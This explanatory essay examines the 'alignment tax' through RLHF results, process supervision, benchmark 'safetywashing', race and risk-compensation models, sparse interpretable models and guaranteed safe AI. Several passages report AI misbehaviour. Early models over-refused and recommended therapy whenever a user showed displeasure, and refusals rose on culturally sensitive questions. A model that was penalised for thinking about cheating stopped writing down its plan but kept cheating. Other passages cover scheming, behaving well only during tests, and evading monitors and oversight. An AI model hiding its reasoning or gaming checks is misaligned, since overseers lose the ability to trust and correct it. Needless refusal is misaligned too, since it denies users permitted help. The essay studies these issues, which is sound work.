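A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected to this kind of baseline, arguing that RLHF would probably make the model even more useful if raters rewarded only helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had trained such models, and people judging only helpfulness preferred them to models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

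As an invented example, suppose people rate the raw model's usefulness at 40 out of 100, the purely helpful model's at 80, and the helpful and harmless model's at 76. The helpful and harmless model then has a tax of −36 points compared with the raw model and 4 points compared with the purely helpful one. The second figure is the relevant one for a company that can already train for helpfulness.

AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, while others have a capability gain built into how they work. It put RLHF in the second group and said that refusals explain little of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version. That may well be true, but the objection concerns the part of the package that customers would not ask for, and it is compatible with the complete package beating a raw model.

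Part of the conflict that Bai and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness was avoidable. Some of their earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because the harmlessness data had taught them what not to do but not how to handle a difficult request well. Training on more helpfulness data partly fixed this, and the conflict was also smaller in larger preference models. The researchers still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat.

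Later evidence on refusals gives less reason to expect scale to solve the problem. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures a safety tax as the extra share of questions that models refuse when the subject is culturally sensitive. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a tax of 11.5 points. Among 17 models of known size, larger ones did not have a clearly lower tax. In two model families, the tax rose with each stage of training after the first. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of size, but the training method seems to matter more.

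A more basic objection is that RLHF makes alignment worse, because it trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice. AE Studio answered that, without techniques like RLHF, leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Both points can be true, because the reply is about people misusing a model and the objection is mostly about a model misbehaving in ways people can't see.

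Bai and colleagues themselves worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". According to *EvalSafetyGap*, experiments on selected models fit the hypothesis that some kinds of training change refusals more readily than they change knowledge and reasoning. If so, an alignment tax might be low or negative partly because the training changed little in the model.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

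Process supervision rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for a correct final answer. This could make the model safer because people judge its steps as well as its answer, which gives it less incentive to reach a correct answer by a method nobody would endorse.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained one model to judge solutions to maths problems by the final answer and another to judge every step, using labels written by people. When each model chose from many attempted solutions to the same problem, the one that judged steps picked a correct solution more often. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, at least in maths.

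The experiment measured accuracy but didn't test the safety benefit, which was inferred from what such training ought to do. The labels also took a lot of human work, which adds to the development tax even if the finished model performs better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had begun to apply the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, to this sort of feedback and to improving maths scores. They thought the term had lost its connection to any specific safety problem.

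In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio described OpenAI's newly released first reasoning model, o1, as the best evidence yet that rewarding each reasoning step (process supervision) improves both capability and alignment. It cited a fourfold improvement on a difficult jailbreak test. But as a reader noted, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way. The improvement is therefore not evidence for process supervision in particular, and might have come from giving the model time to consider its safety rules before answering.

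In its announcement of o1, OpenAI said that it wanted to read the model's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and so could not train it to comply with company policies.

The two aims can conflict when a grader reads the model's chain of thought, because the grader rewards steps that look good to it. A model that is planning to cheat can earn that reward by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for thinking about cheating on coding tasks. The model stopped mentioning its intention to cheat, but much of the cheating continued.

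A developer can avoid this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the grader and rewarding only the answer, as OpenAI has done in some of its safety training. The reasoning then remains more useful to a monitor, which may justify a monitorability tax, but the model gets no feedback on individual steps. Rewarding correct algebra is presumably less dangerous than punishing suspicious thoughts, but it still trains the model to write its reasoning for an audience, and how far that habit will spread is hard to predict.

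### Self-other overlap

AE Studio was most excited about techniques based on how people cooperate, such as self-other overlap. Researchers train a model to have similar internal activations when it processes a situation involving itself and the same situation involving someone else. To deceive someone, a model presumably has to treat that person's interests differently from its own, and the training is meant to reduce that difference. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio predicted that methods like this would give AI systems new social abilities as well as better intentions.

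AE Studio's researchers later tried self-other overlap on three open models. The models then gave far fewer deceptive answers in simple scenarios, such as one about whether to tell a would-be burglar where the valuables are. General ability did not measurably change in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two, which suggests a small alignment tax or none, but not the predicted gain in capability. These are good results for a training method that takes little compute, although the scenarios were short and artificial.

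There is also a theoretical objection that an agent pursuing one goal will achieve less of it if it has to serve another. AE Studio replied that the interests of other agents should be part of the system's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on this. Understanding what other people want is certainly useful to an AI system, but the system might be able to do this without caring about them, as a con artist does. In that case, adding concern for others would make the system less capable.

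Another reader suggested large synthetic datasets that show good values and obedient AI systems. Companies might adopt them because they already use synthetic data to improve capabilities. Alignment pretraining is fairly similar. Tice and colleagues found that it had a marginal effect on general capabilities, which they hope to address with minor changes. Its alignment tax is also near zero, but apparently not negative.

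### Safety scores that rise with capability

A method can also appear to have a negative tax because the safety test mostly measures capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Companies may do it for publicity, and researchers may do it to win grants. People also tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

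To find tests that allow this, Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capabilities score. They put the results of 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as maths and common sense, into a table *B*, with one row per model and one column per test, and put the columns on the same scale. They then calculated PC₁, the set of weights on the tests that spreads the models out most. The score for model *i* is

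capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
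|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating back the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first three safety tests follow capability at least as closely as capability tests follow one another. Around half of the safety tests had this problem. More capable models scored as less safe on the tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

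How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy depends on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of 20.1%. A developer could therefore improve a model's Brier score by making the model more accurate without making it better calibrated.

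Higher scores on both safety and capability tests are therefore not enough to establish a negative tax. The method should improve safety by more than one would expect from the capability it adds. Most of the examples above don't include a test of this, although the self-other overlap experiments at least target a specific bad behaviour.

The correlations compare finished models from many developers, and the developers who can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Scores on a safety test could therefore rise with capability even if safety training caused much of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply a safety method to some copies of a model and not to others.

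Later studies found that the link between safety scores and general capability depends a lot on details such as how a test is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of +0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly accepted had a correlation of only +0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models.

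The tests also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it had the worst score on R-Judge for accepting safe records. Wang and colleagues' scoring of AgentHarm doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails. An incompetent model can therefore score as safe, and then score as less safe when it becomes more capable.

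*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger set of 56 tests. Capability tests with the same label generally ranked models similarly, while tests that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often did not. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because safety may have more separate parts than maths does. But it makes a single safety score weak evidence for a negative alignment tax.

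*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that the agents' capability and safety improve only partly together. Training aimed at safety reduced their vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict. This is encouraging for targeted safety methods, but it also suggests that developers won't get the same protection just by building more capable agents.

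### Whether profitable methods need safety researchers

If a safety method improves capabilities enough to cover its cost, companies have a reason to develop it anyway. A safety researcher who works on it then only makes it available sooner, which may make little difference. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their correlations, that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers should move to problems that will remain.

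A method that makes a system better behaved and more capable can still leave it more dangerous overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. AE Studio itself accepted in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* that better capabilities can help models get around oversight, and it thought the techniques on its list very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence.

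A reader replied that the strategy assumes unaligned superintelligence is not coming soon. AE Studio said it hoped there was enough time and that, given the uncertainty, it was better for alignment to advance more than it otherwise would. The reader agreed, provided that the arrival date doesn't depend on what researchers do. But it does, at least a little, because making AI more useful attracts money and talent to AI, which could shorten the time left for alignment work that no company will pay for.

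Another reader pointed out in response to *The case for a negative alignment tax* that safe AI can still be harder to build than dangerous AI, even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average. Suppose the easiest dangerous form of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) takes ten years to build and the easiest safe form takes twelve. Suppose also that alignment research makes every product built along the way 5% more useful. The average tax on products is then negative, but a company that skips the last two years of safety work still builds transformative AI first.

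AE Studio granted this, saying it wanted techniques strong enough to change which kind of transformative AI an ambitious company would try to build, not just any capability gain that comes out of alignment research. That goal is reasonable, but it is much more demanding than the one RLHF has met. A company can use RLHF to improve its product without learning how to align a superintelligence.

Even if an alignment technique has a negative tax and improves the product, spending on it would still set a company back if the same money could buy more capability through chips. AE Studio replied that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to add a capability. This is plausible for early RLHF, since people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model to those of the much larger GPT-3. It's less obvious for the next technique, because every large company already has the easy gains.

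One good reason for safety researchers to work on methods even when they are profitable is that getting a safety method a few years earlier could be valuable if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, about five years before InstructGPT, and nobody knows how long companies would have taken to find it on their own. An earlier start helps only if the method brings safety forward by more than it brings danger forward, and people still disagree about whether RLHF did.

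The other reply is that companies often have several profitable designs to choose from, and competition doesn't necessarily lead them to the safest one. Suppose two designs would earn about the same amount, but people can monitor only one of them. Modest research that makes the safer design slightly better could lead the whole industry to adopt it, and might have a large effect even though the design is profitable. This seems to be the strongest case for work on negative taxes, because companies would not have chosen the safer design without the research.

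## When developers adopt a safety method without being required to

Companies already pay for some safety methods that no law requires. How much a company spends this way depends on the size of its safety budget and the pressure from its competitors. After adopting a method that makes its systems safer, a company may also decide that it can accept a riskier system.

### What a safety budget buys

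Suppose a developer will give up at most 10% of a system's usefulness for safety. Monitoring the system reduces its usefulness by 2% and the risk of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Extra testing reduces usefulness by 5% and risk by 5 points, and having people approve the system's major actions reduces usefulness by 15% and risk by 9 points. If these effects add up, the developer can adopt both monitoring and testing, which together reduce usefulness by 7% and risk by 9 points.

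Suppose researchers then halve the loss of usefulness from human approval to 7.5%. The company can now combine human approval with monitoring, which removes 13 points of risk for a total loss of 9.5%. If someone instead persuades the company to accept a 22% loss, it can use all three methods without improving any of them and remove 18 points. These are the two ways to reduce risk in Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model. Accepting a larger loss removes more risk here, but the company has to more than double its original limit.

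All of this assumes that the company chooses the safety measures that remove the most risk for the resources they take. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood's post on the model, thinks the assumption fits a careful developer in a hurry. This developer shares the beliefs and values of people who worry about AI risk, but can't take as long as it would like. For example, a competitor might be a year behind, and the developer might think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up.

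A careful developer in this position has to weigh the danger from its own system against the danger of falling behind. If it has a one-year lead and the remaining work would take ten months at full speed, a safety method that slows everything by 20% stretches the work to twelve and a half months, longer than the lead. A 15% slowdown stretches it to just under twelve months, which barely fits. The size of the lead limits how much slowdown the developer can accept, and arguing that safety is important won't raise that limit, because the developer already agrees.

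A larger lead might also help. Shlegeris points out that making a careful developer more capable should lead it to spend more on safety, since each further bit of progress is worth less to it. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice because capabilities leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. Better evidence about which dangers are real might help too. If the developer learns that its models are likely to scheme (pretend to be aligned while working towards other goals), it has good reason to accept a longer delay.

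The model can also fit a company that cares much less about the risk but has to keep some people who care more. Here "usefulness" means whatever the company wants, and "safety" means what the concerned people want. The simplest example is a group of valuable employees who could threaten to quit. The company agrees to accept changes up to some total loss of usefulness, and the employees choose which changes to ask for. They will ask for the ones that remove the most risk within that limit, so the company trades usefulness for safety efficiently even though it isn't especially interested in safety. The employees can also check whether the company keeps its promises, because they work there.

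Persuasion can increase the budget at this kind of company. Some developers share the concerned employees' values but think a catastrophe is less likely. Good evidence might change their minds, and they would probably be grateful if it did. But Shlegeris expects the evidence to be confusing enough that developers can discount part of it, even after models become much more powerful.

The safety-usefulness model doesn't apply when the pressure comes from people with different ideas about what is safe, since the company will then choose whatever satisfies them. Even where the model applies, a method may not keep providing the same amount of safety. A reader of Redwood's post worried that models with better hacking skills could defeat many of the cheap monitors that companies might adopt. The monitoring in the invented example could still cost 2% next year but remove only 1 point of risk.

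### What competition does to the budget

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model companies that race to develop a dangerous technology. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Two functions describe what it gets in return:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

In the first function, p is the performance of the company's system and X_p is the compute it spends on performance. B is how productively the company turns compute into performance, and β is how quickly performance grows with compute. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles performance.

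In the second function, s is safety, measured as the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of a safe outcome. X_s is the compute the company spends on safety, and A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the company spends more on safety. If θ is zero or below, better performance doesn't make safety harder. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible example, because few people would buy one that performs well but isn't safe.

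The companies then compete for a prize worth 1. With two companies, the first wins with probability

q = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

so a company that doubles its rival's performance wins two times in three. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each company pays a cost d. In the basic version of the model either company can cause the disaster, and a company's expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

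where σ is the probability that neither company causes a disaster and r is the price of compute. A company in this model cares about safety only because a disaster would cost it the prize and d. It ignores the harm to everyone else, which is a large part of why it spends too little.

In the model, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ < α/β, even though it lets a company buy more of everything, including safety. If θ is above that ratio, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely, at least when the companies are identical.

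To see why, suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so that the ratio is 1, and that compute becomes cheap enough for each company to buy four times as much for both safety and performance. Quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds of a safe outcome, and quadrupling performance compute doubles performance. If θ = 2, doubling performance divides the odds by four, so on balance they fall by half. If θ = 0.5, it divides them by only about 1.4, so on balance they rise by about 40%.

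| | One company safe | Both companies safe |
|---|---|---|
| Before compute gets cheaper | 90% | 81% |
| After, with θ = 0.5 | 93% | 86% |
| After, with θ = 2 | 82% | 67% |

This example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. In the full model, the companies can also change the split, but the condition on θ stays the same.

The alignment tax enters the model through A and θ. A better safety method might raise A, so that the same compute produces more safety, or lower θ, so that safety doesn't become so much harder as systems improve. If θ stays at 2, a method that doubles A offsets one fourfold increase in compute, and researchers need another equally good method for the next. Lowering θ below 1 would remove the need for these repeated improvements. Christiano wanted something close to this, a general method that keeps up with improvements in capability. That is a demanding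 standard for most of the methods described earlier, which researchers have tested on a few models of similar strength.

These numbers are not forecasts. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they used a program to find the equilibrium, in which neither company would gain by changing only its own spending. Their claims held for each of the many combinations of values they tried, which is good evidence about the model but not a proof. The model also leaves out skilled labour and data. Many experiments show that performance grows with compute in roughly the assumed way, but there is far less research on whether safety does.

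The results about helping one company are perhaps more useful, because they test the idea that a bigger lead makes a developer more careful. If one company gets compute at a low enough price, its rival can't keep up, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. The favoured company no longer has to put everything into performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is fairly low, a modest discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because the rival is still close enough to compete and may do so by neglecting safety.

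Even making safety easier for the more cautious company can backfire. When two companies differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better in this model to help the less worried one. Helping the cautious company pushes its reckless rival to take more risk, and the cautious company wouldn't increase its own risk-taking as much if the rival got the help instead. But it is better to help the cautious company if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

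Besides Redwood's careful developer, who spends a longer lead on safety, we therefore have to consider what the company behind that developer will do. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper by one of its authors, suggests that changing the price of compute isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better. It would give them something in return for their alignment tax, and nobody would have to force them to accept it.

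The number of competitors probably matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents another model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and concludes that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In the model, beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company in that position might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still spend very little on safety.

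### When better safety leads to more risk

Lowering the alignment tax may have a drawback, because people often respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) suggests that RLHF may be an example in AI. It makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have without it.

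Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a race model by Robert Trager and colleagues (2022), describes how competition could undo a breakthrough in alignment. Suppose researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns how to use it. A company could then make its systems safer at the same performance, build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, or build still more powerful ones at a higher level of risk. If its rivals build more powerful systems, it may feel that it has to do the same. A few years later, the systems could be just as dangerous as before.

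The benefit usually shrinks but doesn't disappear, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. In Trager's model, total risk can also end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this an edge case and thinks these conditions are very unlikely to hold in practice.

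Trammell's simpler model has only one company and no race, and it shows how such an increase could happen. The company chooses a level of capability, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance that its system doesn't cause an existential catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

so more capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the outcome is worth C + k to the company, where k is the value of a world without its AI system. A catastrophe is worth 0. The company chooses the C that makes P × (C + k) as large as possible, which is C = S − k, or no AI system at all if S is smaller than k.

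Let k = 1, so that the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. With S = 1, the company deploys nothing and everyone survives. If safety researchers double their work to S = 2, the company sets C = 1, and the chance of survival drops to e^(−1/2), or 61%. This is the right choice by the company's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21, but everyone else bears most of the extra risk.

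More safety work then makes survival less and less likely, as long as the company can keep raising C. But suppose technology or cost keeps the company from raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if C has no limit | Survival if C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Once the company reaches the limit, it can't turn further safety work into more capability, so the work makes everyone safer. Trammell compares this with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for accidents to happen. Later ones made each flight much safer, because there is only so much to gain from flying recklessly.

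The result also depends on k. If the company thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, then k = 0 and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks a world without AI is worse than a catastrophe, then k is negative and safety work helps. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, and in that case safety work can backfire.

Overestimating its own safety makes all of this worse for a company. Suppose it believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and S = 2, it sets C = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. A cheap method with impressive test results could easily cause this overconfidence if the tests miss the failures that matter.

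The limit on capability also matters in Trager's model, where Modeling Cooperation calls it the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A company that ignores safety already operates at this boundary, so a safety improvement reduces risk without leading the company to push performance further. A somewhat careful company operates below the boundary, and a small safety improvement may lead it to move closer. As the cost of alignment falls, total safety in the model can stay flat until the companies reach the boundary and only then start to rise. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety method moves the boundary itself, which could happen with the methods from the previous section that also make systems more capable.

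A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies weren't holding back much. If they proceed at nearly full speed whatever the risk, safety work can't make them much less cautious, so it is straightforwardly good. Trammell largely agreed that this was the situation in 2024, but he thought it could change. If future systems offer enormous benefits but also carry large risks, companies will have a reason to hold back, and risk compensation may become strong.

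This makes the case for lowering the alignment tax stronger for some companies than for others. Reckless companies would probably turn little of a safety improvement into extra risk, but they will adopt a method only if its alignment tax is very low. Careful companies will accept a higher tax, but they are also more likely to use the method as a reason to take more risk. Methods with a tax low enough for reckless companies therefore seem the safest investment. However, a method that works only on today's systems won't protect anyone from the next generation, even if it does little to tempt companies to take more risk.

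### Methods with a dial

A company can also adopt a safety method and then use very little of it, because many methods let developers choose how much capability to give up for safety.

Companies can choose how much of some safety methods to use. For example, they decide how long to test a system before release. Some testing makes the product better, so even a company with no interest in safety will do it. Beyond that point, each extra week takes time and staff that could have gone into the next model. Companies can also require human approval for every action an AI system takes, only for purchases above $10,000, or only for changes to the system's own code. They also decide how much money, computing power and internet access to give the system. With more of these, it can do more good work, but also more damage if something goes wrong.

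Anthropic's classifiers illustrate how an adjustable setting affects a method's measured tax. A developer could raise the probe's threshold so that the probe passed 1% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of about 5.5%. The developer would use less compute and refuse fewer harmless requests, and could still truthfully say that it uses the same method, but it would probably also miss more dangerous requests. Anyone who reports that a method has a 1% tax therefore needs to state the setting, and an outsider needs to know the setting to judge whether a company has adopted the method.

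Competition tends to push developers towards less safe settings. Ambitious people want to get ahead, optimistic people think the danger is small, and desperate people may have a dying child or a failing company and feel that they can't wait. Only some of them need to act on these motives, because a company that relaxes its safety settings a little gets a slightly better product, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. This happens even though no one has decided to abandon the safety method.

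A method with a dial can still be a good one, and since almost every method has a dial, rejecting them all would leave very little. It is more sensible to judge a method by how much capability a system loses at the safe setting. If it loses almost none, few people will bother to move the dial. If the system becomes useless for important work, however much extra time or compute the developer adds, the alignment tax at that setting is nearly infinite, even if it is only 1% at the setting most companies use. It also helps if outsiders can see the setting, since a company may be more willing to keep to the safe one when it can check that its rivals are doing so.

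Weakening a safety method's settings differs from risk compensation, in which the company leaves the method alone and takes more risk elsewhere. A company could do both, and each step might look reasonable to the person who takes it. For example, the company could adopt a cheap monitor, release a more capable model because the monitor is there, and later make the monitor less sensitive because customers complain about false alarms.

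### How large real budgets are

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was DALL·E 2, whose competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. He called this only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Stable Diffusion would probably have spread quickly whatever its safeguards were, because people could download it and run it themselves.

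Even a monopolist has some reason to avoid an alignment tax, because customers pay less for a worse model, aligning it costs money, and each day of delay loses sales. But a monopolist can survive losses that a company in a close race might not. This is roughly why the favoured company in the compute-price model becomes so safe once its rival has dropped out.

The 10% figure is a judgement about a market, not a measurement, and it doesn't apply equally to every use of AI. A bank might pay 10% more for a system that never sends its private data to the wrong person, even if a student would not. The figure also doesn't apply to development taxes, which a large company can spread over billions of requests.

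Companies' decisions since then are compatible with budgets of a few per cent, but they don't establish a limit. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have worked so hard to reduce its classifiers' overhead if the original figure of about 24% had been comfortable. OpenAI pays to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's public tool use, but it released Astra despite its lower monitorability, so it apparently wasn't willing to give up the better model for the more readable one. We can't turn these decisions into a percentage without knowing what the monitoring costs or how much performance a more readable Astra would have lost.

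A company could readily accept a month's delay to a model and still refuse a 10% performance tax, so its willingness to delay is limited evidence about its budget. Suppose a model will earn $100 million a month for ten months until a successor replaces it. Releasing it a month late, with the successor still on schedule, costs up to $100 million. If a 10% performance tax reduced sales by 10%, it would also cost $100 million over the ten months. But if Leike is right about how easily customers switch, the tax might drive away half of them and cost $500 million.

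The delay also has to achieve something. If the company spends the month finding and fixing a fault, the model may be permanently safer. If it spends the month building a safeguard that slows the model down, the performance tax begins on the day of release, and the delay doesn't show how long the company will keep accepting it. If the company only waits for public attention to fade, it makes a real sacrifice without any lasting gain in safety.

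How much it helps for one company to accept a lasting tax depends on who else can cause a disaster. Suppose three developers can each cause one independently. Two have a 99% chance of avoiding it, and the third has an 80% chance. The chance that none causes a disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 78%. If the two careful developers improve to 99.9%, this rises only to about 80%. If the careless one improves to 90%, it rises to about 88%. In this case, a method with a tax low enough for the least willing developer to accept would be worth far more than an excellent one that only the careful developers will use.

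The calculation changes if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the careless developer has a 10% chance of winning, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80, or about 97%. A careful leader can then protect everyone by staying ahead, so it matters much less whether the other companies adopt its methods.

Which of these is closer to the truth may depend on how trailing developers respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a July 2022 model of technology races between states, suggests that a trailing country may hold off on using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the country isn't very capable. For a time, safety would then depend on a careful leader's own safety budget rather than its rivals'. But the model concerns states deciding whether to deploy a technology, and a company that is losing customers may be less patient.

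## Expensive methods and what it takes to have them ready

No company in a close race will choose to run its main product on a safety method that multiplies its computing bill by 100. Researchers still work on such methods because they might provide what cheap monitors and refusal training can't, such as an explanation of how a model reaches its answers or a proof that it will stay within certain limits. If a mandate comes, or someone finds a use where the cost is acceptable, a lot will depend on how advanced this research is.

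### Models built to be readable

Nobody can work out what an ordinary language model will do by looking at its weights, the learned numbers that connect its parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One possible explanation, called superposition, is that the model squeezes a much larger and tidier network into too few neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train a more interpretable network directly. They trained transformers, the usual type of language model, on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of others, which pushes the model towards simpler mechanisms.

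The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could without spoiling its answers, by freezing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining parts form a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the answers, so the model was using it.

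The circuit for closing quotes has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the type of mark to the position where the model predicts the closing quote.

Another circuit determines how many brackets close a list by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism revealed a failure that ordinary testing might have missed, which is why one would want this kind of understanding of a dangerous model.

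Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. If the compute to train a dense model cost $100 million, the compute to train its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Part of the excess comes from a training procedure that leaves many neurons inactive, and part from software that can't yet take much advantage of the zeros. The researchers see considerable room for improvement in both. But they expect fundamental constraints to keep these models far less efficient than dense ones, and they don't think anyone will train a frontier model (among the most capable of its time) this way. They find it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion weights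 in 2020.

A less compute-intensive option is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of the kind of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind. A second test had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building such sparse models for a few important behaviours, such as deception, which would take far less compute than explaining a whole frontier model. The idea is promising, but deception is presumably much harder to isolate than a quotation mark.

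### Proofs about a model of the world

Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to provide such a guarantee, which they say requires three things. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the modelers are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check that the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

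Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would describe how the pressure changes when a valve opens, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below a limit. The verifier would try to prove that the system's actions keep the pressure below that limit in every situation the world model allows. If it can't find a proof, it might still establish that the chance of exceeding the limit is small, for example below one in a million per year.

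Testing can't provide the same assurance, because testers may miss a failure that users later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Test results also become less reliable when conditions change. A million safe miles are weaker evidence that a self-driving car is safe once other drivers have learned to take advantage of it. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

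Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The comparison suggests that better theory can help, but a bridge needs only a fairly simple world model. Guaranteed safe AI, by definition, needs a world model that covers every future effect that matters to the specification. That might be a few hundred quantities for the chemical plant, but for an assistant that writes emails it includes what people will do after reading them.

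Much of the alignment tax would be a development tax, since experts would have to build the world model and agree on a formal definition of harm. Verification also takes compute. The performance tax could be large too, because the system is allowed to take only actions that the verifier can show to be safe, which excludes many useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these systems could remain competitive with ones that have no guarantees. Nobody has built a frontier system this way, so there are no measurements of the tax to check that claim against.

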